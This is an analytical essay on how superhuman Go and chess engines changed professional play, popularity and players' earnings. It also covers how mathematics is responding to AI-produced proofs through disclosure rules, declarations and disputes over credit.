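Choi and colleagues examined the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019, 749,190 moves in all. They used the engine Leela Zero to compare the probability of winning after each player's move with the probability after the engine's own choice. Before Leela's release, the average move was 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's choice. Afterwards the gap was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. The improvement grew from one quarter to the next, which fits gradual learning better than a sudden change in how people recorded or selected games. Moves that lowered the probability of winning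 by ten points or more became a third less common.

Over the first 30 moves, players under 27 improved by about 0.2 points per move more than older players, although the two groups had followed parallel trends before 2017. Over the first 180 moves, the younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.05 points per move. These averages imply about 0.02 points per move for moves 31 to 180, so about two thirds of the total extra improvement came from the first 30 moves. Weak and strong professionals both improved, the weak ones slightly more.

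In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to score 5.8 million moves played by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, taking up to 60 moves from each game. Decision quality barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. This pattern is strong evidence that something unusual happened around the time of AlphaGo, and rules out a steady improvement that would have continued anyway.

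Shin and colleagues also tested whether players had simply memorised engine moves. About 40% of all moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games differ from every earlier game by move 21. Players' replies improved too when an opponent had just departed from the engine's choice.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences from the first move. They are less effective at detecting memorised play in part of the board. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner (*joseki*) and can play one from memory even if the other three corners look different from any earlier game. The tests would count such moves as fresh decisions. A player who remembered the engine's second choice would also pass the first test.

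### The slower change in chess

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analysed 11.6 million decisions by top chess players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no such jump. Only the youngest of these players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived together. The article is inconsistent about the effect of the neural-network engines of the late 2010s. Its abstract reports no significant effect on the best players so far, but its introduction describes a marked improvement.

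Chess players would be expected to improve steadily if they learned from engines that improved a little every year. Go programs went from amateur level to superhuman in about two years, so Go professionals had decades' worth of possible lessons available at once. But better coaching, databases or more tournaments could have produced much the same steady rise in chess, so the chess data are weaker evidence about the effect of engines than the Go data are.

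The record for the youngest chess grandmaster suggests that access to training mattered more than the engine's exact strength. Bobby Fischer set the record in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and it stood until 1991. By 2002 it had fallen to 12 years and 7 months. Engines became far stronger over the next two decades, but by 2024 the record had fallen by only three more months. Another reason for the slowdown may be that children are close to the youngest age at which the title is possible.

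### Whether players explore or copy

Shin and colleagues credit part of the improvement in Go to novelty. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. After superhuman engines arrived, this move came earlier and was better. The table gives their regression results for move quality, in percentage points of winning probability relative to other moves before AlphaGo.

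| Type of move | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

The first new move improved by 1.11 points, nearly twice as much as the others. But it was still slightly worse than the others, so new moves had mostly stopped hurting players rather than started giving them an advantage. Each game has only one such move, so if it improves by 1.11 points and the other 59 improve by 0.60 each, it contributes about 3% of the total gain. Novelty may have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players then handled well, but the regression can't show that. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established that engines caused the novelty or that the novelty caused the better play.

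Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reaches a less exciting conclusion from the same commercial database. He looked at the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and calculated the effective number of openings in each period:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. Two equally common openings give a D of 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.4 because the rare opening adds little variety. The database contains 256 different two-move openings, but D for the whole period is about 11. The eight most common openings account for 90% of games.

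Variety in Go openings reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and recovered moderately when superhuman engines arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no major new family of openings appeared. Openings had changed far more in the early twentieth century.

Engines therefore can't have caused the main loss of variety in the first moves. Beheim links this loss to the growth of the Go community. Since the Second World War, variety has been greatest when players belonged to many small groups, and it declined as those groups merged into a few large, well-connected ones. Good ideas spread faster in a large network, and alternatives disappear sooner. Engines may still have narrowed the choices later in the opening. After one popular start, in which the players take the same kind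 of point in neighbouring corners, the range of continuations grew greatly in the internet years and shrank after AlphaGo.

Games can become more novel and more alike at the same time, because novelty compares a game with all earlier games, while variety compares the games of one period with each other. Suppose players know an opening so well that their games usually follow earlier ones until move 12. An engine then recommends a different sixth move, and everybody adopts it. The first game with this move departs from earlier games at move 6. The next may depart at move 7 or 8, because hardly anyone has explored what follows. Until players have played enough games to know the new branch as well as the old one, every game scores high on novelty, even though all the players have made the same change.

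If this explanation is right, novelty should fall again as players fill in the new branches. Shin and colleagues' data end in 2021, which is too early to tell whether it will. To check whether players were copying engines, the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the pre-2016 record, and the rise in novelty hardly changed. But at 60 moves a game, that is only about 10,000 games, and professionals who train every day may have seen many sequences that were not among them.

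An engine's own move preferences can be more varied than those of human players. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, measured how evenly players and the program spread their choice of White's first move. Converted into effective numbers (the number of equally common moves that would give the same spread), their figures are 1.3 first moves for games recorded before 1800, 3.7 for top-level play at the end of the twentieth century and 7.3 for AlphaZero before it starts searching. Human players who copied AlphaZero's spread would have become more varied, but they become less varied if they all pick the move with the highest score.

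### More unsettled positions, but from 2008

Engines may also have changed how professionals play after the opening. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled parts of a Go board depend on each other. The researchers place a stone on a random empty point and use KataGo to estimate how this changes the likely owner of each group and contested area. They repeat this many times, then give two areas a stronger link if their likely owners tend to change together and if the areas are close to each other.

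The resulting measure, called tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. It indicates how far a change in one area can spread through the others. If every link has a strength of 1, four areas linked in two separate pairs have a tension of 1, while four areas all linked to each other have a tension of 3. When all four are linked, a player can't settle a fight in one area without affecting the rest.

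Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed high since. Professional games now have nearly as much tension as Leela Zero's. Cerioli and colleagues argue that players used to simplify too early and learned from engines to leave more of the board unsettled.

The timing is a problem for that argument, which links the start of the rise to early programs such as Crazy Stone, because those programs played at amateur level. Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professionals' moves after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone, and professionals in 2008 had even less to learn from the earlier programs. Something else probably started the trend, perhaps a change in which countries' players dominated the top events, and AlphaGo then strengthened it. The exact starting date is also uncertain, because each point on the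 curve averages about 150 games from four years.

Among amateurs, tension falls as rank rises, so high tension is not in itself a sign of skill. Beginners produce even more of it than random moves do, because they fight at close quarters and leave many weak groups. Cerioli and colleagues take this as evidence that professionals changed their style rather than simply getting better. In balanced positions, human errors become more frequent as the middle of the game goes on, while engine errors stay rare. Apparently, professionals have become more willing to enter complicated positions but do not handle them as well as engines do.

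### When the tutor also marks the exam

Most of these studies use an engine to judge whether people have improved, so they can mistake copying the engine for playing better. This problem is clearest in the work of Choi and colleagues, who graded moves with Leela Zero, the program that South Korea's national team had used for training. Suppose two opening moves are equally good, but Leela Zero rates one of them a percentage point higher. If every player switches to that move, the measured quality of play rises by one point, although nobody plays any better. KataGo is a different program, but it learned in a similar way and probably overrates some of the same moves.

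The engines are so much stronger than people that most of the large errors they identify must be real. The small differences they find in the opening, where the gains were greatest, are less certain.

Results of games between people avoid the problem, because an engine doesn't decide who wins. Choi and colleagues report that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones before Leela's release and 58.5% afterwards. After controlling for other differences, they estimate that the younger players gained 2.4 percentage points, equivalent to about 17 Elo points. This is the best sign that studying with engines helps in competition. Better moves in the opening explained only about 19% of the gain, so the younger players must have improved in other ways too, or benefited from something unrelated to engines.

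Game results, by contrast, can show only who improved more, because nobody's winning percentage changes if everyone improves equally. Finding out whether the whole profession has improved would require testing professionals year after year against a fixed opponent they don't train with, such as an old engine at a constant handicap.

The studies also lack a control group without access to engines. After 2017 any professional could download a superhuman engine, so Choi and colleagues compared groups that probably used engines more with groups that probably used them less. Young players improved more than old ones, and Chinese and South Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who seem to have adopted engines more slowly. These differences probably understate the effect, because the comparison groups used engines too. But age and nationality also affect coaching, motivation and time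 to practise, and nobody recorded how many hours each player spent with an engine. None of the studies randomly assigned players to train with or without an engine.

### Learning ideas from AlphaZero

A more direct way to test understanding is to teach players an idea and then give them unfamiliar positions where it applies. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues did this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that separated the plans it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples and that were not already common in human games.

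Four grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and finally tried new ones. All four did better in the last round than in the first. Since the final positions were new, the grandmasters could not have improved by remembering particular moves.

The experiment shows that people can quickly learn at least some of what a superhuman program has learned. It doesn't show how much, because it had only four players and no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. AlphaZero's choice also counted as the right answer, so the grandmasters may partly have learned to predict the program. Their results in later games would be a better measure, but any effect of learning a few concepts would probably be too small to see with only four players.

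### Accepting the answer without the reason

Players in 2026 hardly look for answers themselves any more, the grandmaster Ján Markoš warns in *Šachům vládnou stroje už dávno* ("Machines have long ruled chess"), a commentary in the Czech weekly Respekt. Jan Gustafsson calls the same habit "hitting spacebar". Even Shin Jin-seo, who is enthusiastic about engines, says that replaying games and discussing them with other players became "almost meaningless" once an engine could give the answer. In those discussions, players also had to explain their reasons to each other.

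Players who have improved with engines give a different account. Shin says engines offer "limitless help" in developing his skills. Magnus Carlsen said in June 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced him and that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". Both were already exceptional and had practiced finding moves unaided for years before they had these programs, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens to a child who has an engine from the first lesson.

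In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) offers some evidence that the strongest players still calculate. He took Maia-3, a newer version of the human-imitating network Maia, which doesn't search ahead, and gave it Stockfish's scores for the 16 most likely moves. The scores raised the share of moves it predicted correctly from 60% to 66% for blitz players rated above 3000 on Lichess, where ratings run higher than FIDE's. They helped most when a natural-looking move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. Carlson concludes that these players were calculating, because memorised engine moves would not explain the pattern.

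Undetected cheating could explain Carlson's result, since someone secretly using Stockfish would also avoid the flawed moves. Carlson removed bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged, which had produced at least three quarters of the moves in his raw data at this level, but he could not remove cheaters Lichess had missed. His result also describes top players, who are the least likely to have stopped thinking.

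The clearest measured harm is still that owners of old chess computers were worse at exploiting human blunders. In *How AI Can Improve Human Performance*, an INSEAD Knowledge article for a general audience, Gaessler and Piezunka recommend combining machine training with practice against people. A modern engine, used badly, can do more harm than those early machines because it gives players answers as well as an opponent. A coach could test for this by giving students Fischer random positions, where they have no memorized openings to rely on, and asking them to explain their choice of move before anyone turns on the engine.

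## Who watches, who pays and who still earns a living

Journalists and players often cite chess as proof that people keep playing after machines surpass them. TheArticle's *The realms of gold* calls it a paradox that the game "has never been more popular", and its author recalls predicting in 1994 that the computer's victory would inspire a new generation. Online chess has grown enormously, but it is less clear whether machines had much to do with it. Go, where machines overtook humans much more abruptly, has had no comparable boom.

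### Chess boomed, but 23 years later

Chess.com, one of several large chess platforms, had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and more than 277 million in November 2026, according to *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026). Accounts overstate the number of players because people abandon them or open several. Users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, about 30 million a day. If every game was between two members, the average account played 20 games that quarter, about one every four or five days.

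The chess boom began in 2020, long after Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997 and phones could play like grandmasters in 2009, so those events probably didn't attract large numbers of new players. Averre credits the pandemic, smartphones and *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix series about a fictional American champion that ranked first in 63 countries after its release in October 2020. The series can't have started the boom, because chess streaming had taken off a few months earlier. From March to August 2020, people watched about 41 million hours of chess on the streaming site Twitch, roughly four times as much as in the previous six months.

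The pandemic can't explain all of the growth either. Chess.com gained about 2.2 million accounts a month between June 2020 and December 2022, when it passed 100 million, and has gained about 3.8 million a month since.

Chess has also boomed without machines. Membership of the American chess federation doubled in 1972, when Bobby Fischer won the world title and no program was close to beating a master.

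Engines probably helped in less dramatic ways, by giving beginners an opponent of any strength at any hour and pointing out their mistakes afterwards. In January 2023, Chess.com had record traffic during a craze for Mittens, a very strong bot with a picture of a kitten. But nobody has measured how many newcomers would have given up without engines. On the other hand, the economist and chess grandmaster Kenneth Rogoff writes in The Asset that the rise of computers was one of his main reasons for retiring from competitive chess in the late 1970s.

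Much of the growth has happened outside organised chess. Viswanathan Anand, the former world champion who became FIDE's deputy president in 2026, told Averre that many new fans have never been to a club and hardly any buy books. The number of players with a FIDE rating is a poor measure of popularity, because FIDE has repeatedly changed who can have one. The minimum rating was originally 2200 for men, had fallen to 1000 by 2012, and has been 1400 since 2024.

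Prize money for the world title has not followed the audience. The last column below adjusts for American inflation.

| World championship match | Prize fund | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov–Karpov, 1990 | $3 million | $7.2 million |
| Kasparov–Kramnik, 2000 | $2 million | $3.6 million |
| Carlsen–Caruana, 2018 | €1 million | $1.4 million |
| Ding–Gukesh, 2024 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

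The richest of these matches took place seven years before Deep Blue's victory. The prize money for one match is a narrow measure of what leading players can earn, since they can now also enter events such as the Total Chess tour, which has a prize fund of $2.7 million. Still, Averre describes chess as "so globally popular yet so commercially underdeveloped". Most new players use private platforms, and FIDE has little presence online. Its new president, the Kazakh billionaire Timur Turlov, wants players to be able to log in to any platform with a FIDE identity and keep one official rating across all of them. He also hopes to recruit a "club" of sponsors, which Fischer random's promoters have already found can be hard.

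### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36, more than three years after losing to AlphaGo. In August 2026 he told the South Korean newspaper Financial News that his profession had lost its meaning for him. He said he had learned Go as an art, which has no correct answers, but once AI arrived, players were in effect studying from an answer sheet. He had wanted to advance the game's technique and inspire others, but felt he could not lead anyone while he had to understand and follow a machine.

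Lee gave that interview ahead of an AI conference where he was due to speak and where the story would appeal to the audience. But he had said much the same in June 2020. In Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he said he would not become a professional if he could start again, because AI had made him question whether Go was really so valuable. Other things may have contributed to his retirement. He had left the professional players' association in 2016 in a dispute over deductions from prize money, and he was at an age when many Go professionals are past their best.

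He has since worked in broadcasting, written books, designed board games and taught at a university, and says he is still looking for his main occupation. He would play AlphaGo again, and regrets only that he prepared so poorly.

### Go's sponsors and players

According to *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), an article on Google's own website, Go became even more popular in Korea after the AlphaGo match. A burst of interest in 2016 is plausible, but it did not secure the game's finances.

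Corporate sponsorship of Korean Go is shrinking and the state has become a major source of money, according to 정 (2026), in *[단독] 바둑에 9년간 300억 정부 예산 투입…성과는 ‘깜깜이’[국비로 놓은 돌]*. The legal basis is a law to promote Go, passed in 2018, whose main sponsor was Cho Hun-hyun, a leading professional player who had become a member of parliament. From 2019 to 2026 the government gave 26.15 billion won, about 3.3 billion a year, to the Korea Baduk Association, which manages the professionals, and a second body that promotes amateur play. Despite the law, the budget fell by 60% in 2024, to 1.54 billion won, before reaching a record 3.9 billion in 2025.

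The most visible failure is a Go stadium in Uijeongbu, north of Seoul. In 2021 the government planned to open it in December 2023, as part of a programme that also included standard ranks and an AI-based test of playing strength, according to Asia Business Daily's *Go Rank and Grade System Standardized... Skill Measurement Using AI*. The Korea Baduk Association was to move in, but now says it can't afford to. 정 (2026), in *'무책임 핑퐁'…411억 의정부 바둑경기장, 노인복지관 된다[국비로 놓은 돌]*, reports that the building is set to become a welfare centre for the elderly and that the city is negotiating the change of use. The project's budget was 41.1 billion won, more than the two Go bodies received in subsidies over eight years.

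Go's decline began well before AlphaGo, at least in Japan. The country's annual leisure survey found more than ten million players in the early 1980s and about 2.5 million in 2015. The survey moved online in 2009, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a change of method is unlikely to explain a fall of three quarters. Korean tournaments were also disappearing before AlphaGo. The Wangwi, a title that a newspaper had sponsored since the 1960s, ended in 2007. The Korean subsidy figures begin in 2019, so they can't show whether AlphaGo made sponsors leave faster.

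Japanese newspapers pay for most of the country's major Go titles, and their own circulation has been falling. From 2024 the Mainichi newspaper cut the winner's prize for the Honinbo, the oldest of these titles, from 28 million to 8.5 million yen and shortened the final from seven games to five. In November 2026 the Japanese Go organisations began their fourth round of crowdfunding to train players, as announced in 日本棋院's *日本の囲碁・ペア碁を未来へ！*. They have had more success with official recognition. The Japanese Olympic Committee recognised their federation in 2025, and in 2026 the federation became the first mind-sport body recognised by the Japan Sport Association.

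China is harder to judge because there is no comparable series of player numbers or sponsorship from before and after 2016. Chinese professionals have remained among the world's best, but their success is weak evidence of how many people play or who pays.

Go had several of the things that helped chess, including smartphones, a pandemic that kept people at home and a hit television drama. In South Korea's *The Glory*, the heroine plays Go while she plans her revenge, as Asia Business Daily's *'The Glory' Song Hye-kyo, Meticulously Preparing Revenge While Playing Baduk* recounts. South Korean sponsors were still leaving in 2026. A machine's victory therefore doesn't make a game flourish by itself, but Go's longer decline also makes it a poor example of a game that machines caused to decline. Live poker's main event drew near-record numbers in 2025, although solvers were cheap by then.

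Sponsors sometimes fund events that feature machines. A publisher of mathematics textbooks and a business newspaper funded Shin Jin-seo's handicap match against KataGo in July 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*. Chess engines also have their own championships. The New Atlantis describes one that ran on Chess.com's servers for a month, with a 200-game final and a live broadcast on Twitch. The play was stronger than in any human event, but such broadcasts have a much smaller audience.

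### When spectators know more than the players

Most chess broadcasts now show an evaluation bar, a strip beside the board whose white part grows when the engine prefers White. The engine's score has no upper limit, so the software has to squeeze it into a strip of fixed length. Lichess uses a curve based on the results of human games:

W = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368 s))

Here, s is the engine's score in pawns and W is the share of the bar that is white. A level position gives 50%, an advantage of one pawn 59%, three pawns 75% and five pawns 86%. An extra pawn moves the bar less when one side is already winning.

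In 1990, a club chess player watching Kasparov had to trust that his moves were good or wait for another grandmaster to find the mistake. Today, the evaluation bar lets a beginner see that the champion has blundered before the champion knows it. Waiting to see whether the opponent will notice is exciting even for someone who couldn't say what the mistake was.

The bar is less helpful when it moves because of a defence that no human would find. Viewers may then blame a player for missing it. Turlov thinks broadcasts still don't show casual fans why a position is difficult. He wants graphics that show the threats on the board and cameras that track where the player is looking.

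### What Korean commentators do with the verdict

Commentators have to speak while the engine's evaluation is already on the screen. *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, July 2026) examines how Korean Go commentators handled this from 2016 to 2025. The study covers 609 YouTube videos, about 1,900 hours, from two television channels and several channels run by individual commentators. Its main sample is 400 popular videos, mostly live broadcasts of major matches and reviews of finished games.

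Software transcribed the videos and picked out sentences about AI. A sentence counted if it named AI or a particular program, or used a term from the engine's display, such as a winning probability, a lead in fractions of a point, or the "blue spot" that marks the recommended move. The rules excluded other uses of these terms, such as references to a player's winning record. Kwak checked 150 of the selected sentences and found that 145 were about AI. A second coder, who did not follow Go, classified a sample almost identically.

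BadukTV is the only channel with videos from every period. In the table, the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Period | Sentences about AI | Share of these that name AI | Sentences naming AI, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2016 | about 0 | – | about 0 |
| March 2016–2017 | 0.38% | 76% | 0.29% |
| 2018–2020 | 1.35% | 45% | 0.60% |
| 2021–2025 | 2.63% | 54% | 1.41% |

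The winning-probability graph was visible 98% of the time in 54 television broadcasts from the last period. On BadukTV, commentators referred to AI in only about one sentence in 38. Kwak concludes that commentators still talk about the numbers but increasingly leave out that they come from AI.

AI has become a routine subject, but the table supports the claim that its name is disappearing less strongly than the study's abstract suggests. The share of sentences about AI that mention it by name is smaller than in the first two years after AlphaGo. But that share rose again after 2020, and commentators now name AI about five times as often as they did in 2016 and 2017. The early share is also based on only 72 sentences.

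The examples are more convincing than the trend. During AlphaGo's first game against Lee, a commentator talked about the machine itself, judging that AI might need longer than expected to catch up with humans. Years later, a commentator on the same channel told viewers, "It says to block on this side now." Korean verb endings can mark a statement as somebody else's, so a speaker can pass on the engine's advice without naming it.

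Other commentators explain the numbers, for example by telling viewers that Black's chances are rising even though the lead is shrinking. Some admit that a human player would struggle to find the engine's recommended move. On personal channels, the recommended moves often appear on the board, and a commentator may point to one and say that this side looks good. A viewer can't tell whether that is the commentator's opinion or the engine's, and the keyword rules can't count such cases.

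Television commentators more often discuss the graph, while those on personal channels more often read out the winning probability. In a small sample of live chats, viewers mentioned AI in 20% of messages around the moments when a commentator had referred to it, compared with 6% at other times. In most of these messages, viewers deferred to the engine, but in a few they challenged it.

Kwak acknowledges that transcripts can't show what commentators believe. The commentators may have accepted the engine's authority, or they may see no point in reading out what is already on the screen.

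### Who earns what

The best human players still earn well, even though free programs are stronger than they are. Their earnings are the easiest to follow because of prize lists. In November 2026 Shin Jin-seo passed Park Junghwan to top the list of career prize money in Korean Go, with 11 billion won (권, 2026, *바둑으로 110억원 번 신진서 9단, 박정환 꺾고 韓 통산 상금 1위*). That averages nearly 800 million won a year over his 14 years as a professional, or about a quarter of what the state pays the two Go bodies together. In chess, Carlsen won $805,000 on the 2025 Fischer random tour alone.

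There is little data on what professionals in the middle of the rankings earn. Prize lists leave out league salaries, lessons and travel costs, so they don't show who can make a living from the game. In a rare documented case, an AI company's announcement published by Startup Recipe offered Korean professionals a fee of 2 million won for each game against its program. The bonus for a win ranged from 300,000 won with a nine-stone handicap to 16 million with two stones and 64 million in an even game. If a professional had a 10% chance of winning with two stones, as in the online games against FineArt, the bonus would average 1.6 million won per game. A few such games would pay well for the time they take but wouldn't provide a living.

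Lee Sedol believes that engines have made life harder for these players. In a July 2026 lecture he said that the top players use AI better, which has widened the gap between them and the rest, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). Choi and colleagues found that weaker professionals improved slightly more than stronger ones, but their data end in 2019 and cover mainly the opening, so Lee could be right about the years since.

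AI could reduce or increase demand for coaches. Students no longer need a coach to find out which move was wrong, and Lee said while demonstrating a Go program in March 2026 that AI teaching could lower the barriers to learning the game (Korea JoongAng Daily reported the event). But a larger public includes more potential students, and they still need an explanation of the moves an engine lists. Nobody has published figures on coaches' fees or student numbers that would show which effect is larger. If Anand is right that newcomers avoid clubs and books, many of them may never look for a coach.

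Engines created much of the work now done by seconds, the analysts who help a chess champion prepare. Seconds run long searches for playable surprises and reduce the results to something a person can remember. If players widely adopted Fischer random, most of this work would disappear. Seconds' contracts are usually private, so their pay can't be compared with what seconds earned before engines.

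Commentators are no longer the only ones who can judge a position, but online channels have given more of them somewhere to work. Streamers don't need to be among the best players, because viewers also come for their personality. Demand, measured by hours watched on Twitch, rose sharply in 2020, but those figures don't show how the income was divided. A few well-known people usually take most of the income on such platforms, so the median chess or Go streamer may earn almost nothing.

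### Kasparov's hope and Lee's loss

In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI* (September 2026), Kasparov called himself the first "knowledge worker to lose their job to a machine". Lee describes himself in nearly the same words. Neither man literally lost his job. Kasparov remained the top-ranked player until he retired in 2005, and no tournament replaced Lee with a computer.

Kasparov argues that democracies need a positive vision of AI and that people can benefit from it without giving up the habits of thought that citizens need. He accepts that the risks are real but considers predictions of the end of the world exaggerated. His examples of its benefits are safer self-driving cars, earlier detection of cancer and a cancer vaccine. He draws on chess for his personal story but for hardly any of his evidence. His examples differ from chess because a patient benefits from a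 good treatment whoever discovers it, while a chess audience has little use for a perfect game that no one struggled to play.

In *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (2026), Judit Polgar, the strongest woman in chess history, and Ernő Rubik, the inventor of the Rubik's Cube, make a case that fits games better. They argue that machines solve such puzzles more efficiently, but that people would lose something more important than efficiency if they stopped thinking, experimenting and failing for themselves. This is a good reason to play, but not necessarily a reason to pay professionals.

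The Decoder contrasts Lee with Carlsen and Kasparov, who both see engines as instructive. The difference may lie in what each wanted from the game. Someone who mainly wants to beat other people still can, and the engine helps with the preparation. Lee also wanted to discover how Go should be played, and after 2016 other players could get a better answer from a program.

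## How mathematics, medicine, software and music are reorganising

AI now does parts of the work in mathematics, medicine, software and music at least as well as people do. No single body governs any of these fields worldwide, so the new rules have come from publishers, state officials, companies and groups of volunteers. Mathematics changed most abruptly. Over a few months in 2026, AI went from helping with research to solving some of the field's most famous problems.

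### Proofs that nobody has read yet

Early in 2026, the First Proof project gave AI systems ten unpublished research problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) reports that independent experts accepted solutions to seven. In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to *No. 025* of a newsletter on AI and science (Torres, 2026), 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. In October, OpenAI released about 700 AI-generated papers. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medallist, said they had "annihilated" his research field, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026).

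In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that humans and AI would prove it around 2050.

The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem to make sure they mean what mathematicians intend, but they can trust the rest without reading it. Members of the Lean community independently compiled the code and confirmed the result. Understanding why the hypothesis is true will take much longer. Reading the proof at 1,000 lines a day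 would take more than 46 years.

Lean also can't determine who deserves the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the fluid equations with Alpöge. According to Torres, Buckmaster says that two days before the announcement, an OpenAI researcher proposed that he write up the result as sole author, without Alpöge. Buckmaster has also asked whether his private sessions with OpenAI's coding tool influenced the proof. OpenAI denies having seen his unpublished work and says his prompts could not have affected its model. Without OpenAI's training records, nobody outside the company can settle whether they did.

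### What mathematicians asked for

Some mathematicians had started to prepare before these results. After a conference in Leiden in September 2025, a working group of 16 people spent eight months writing recommendations, which Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The declaration asks authors to describe their tools in a separate section of each paper and to take full responsibility for the paper's correctness and citations. It also says that only people should receive credit. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

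The union can't make AI companies follow these recommendations, and the companies have ignored the one about credit. Jin and colleagues cite "Alpöge and Claude Fable 5" for a counterexample to a well-known conjecture, and they cite other results that name only Claude or OpenAI as the author.

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a second declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. When companies use such problems as a benchmark for their models and rush to announce the answers, this process may never happen. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They accept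 that AI could also speed up real understanding, and they do not call for a ban or propose any specific rule.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the original statement within a week. One response is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He argues that mathematicians already accept proofs that no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, and that groups of mathematicians could work out what an AI proof means in the same way. Nguyen works for a company that builds AI systems, but his precedent is a good one. The classification differs from the Riemann proof in that the people who wrote each part presumably understood it when they published it.

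A dispute at the California Institute of Technology led to a concrete change. In August, students there announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems for 40 hours. Anthropic promised $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI matched it. A graduate student, Tasmin Chu, drafted an open letter against the event, and about 2,000 mathematicians signed it. About as many people applied to take part or judge. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch, *Transformation*, describes how Tao and a Caltech professor got the two sides to talk.

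The organisers and their critics agreed that teams should look for new proofs of old results instead of solving open problems. One candidate was a theorem whose 1963 proof ran to more than 250 pages and filled an entire issue of a journal. After the 40 hours, some teams would spend two months revising their work with mentors. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship as the talks began, and Anthropic and the organisers parted by agreement. A trading firm and a nonprofit that Tao leads took over the funding, and the organisers scheduled the new event for mid-November.

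Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, describes an online repository where specialist mathematicians fix missing citations and unclear arguments in the papers OpenAI published in October. He also reports that the Simons Foundation has started a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI contribute cash, tools and computing power, so they help pay for the standards mathematicians will use to judge their products.

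### How many papers disclose AI use

Publishers have more power than the declarations' signatories, because they can refuse a paper. According to *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), Springer plans to require a statement on AI use with every new submission by the end of 2026. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants all journals and conferences to require detailed statements. His essay opens with such a statement, listing the model he used and four tasks he gave it, including finding words when he could remember only their definitions.

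Disclosure of AI use has already become much more common. Jin and colleagues used a language model to search all 32,944 mathematics papers posted on the main preprint server between 1 March and 20 August 2026 for statements about AI. The model had to support every answer with a verbatim quotation. They counted AI use as substantive if it contributed to the mathematics, for example by constructing or verifying a proof, and as non-substantive if it only helped with language, code or references.

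| Month in 2026 | Papers | Any disclosed AI use | Substantive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| April | 5,097 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| May | 5,525 | 7.8% | 3.1% |
| June | 6,106 | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| July | 6,464 | 14.9% | 7.3% |
| August, to the 20th | 4,487 | 24.1% | 14.1% |

By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI, according to Quanta's article *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Some of the increase in disclosure may come from authors being more open about using AI rather than using it more, since the Leiden group began urging them to disclose in June. Over the whole period, 11.7% of combinatorics papers disclosed substantive use, compared with 2.2% of papers on partial differential equations, the field that includes Navier–Stokes.

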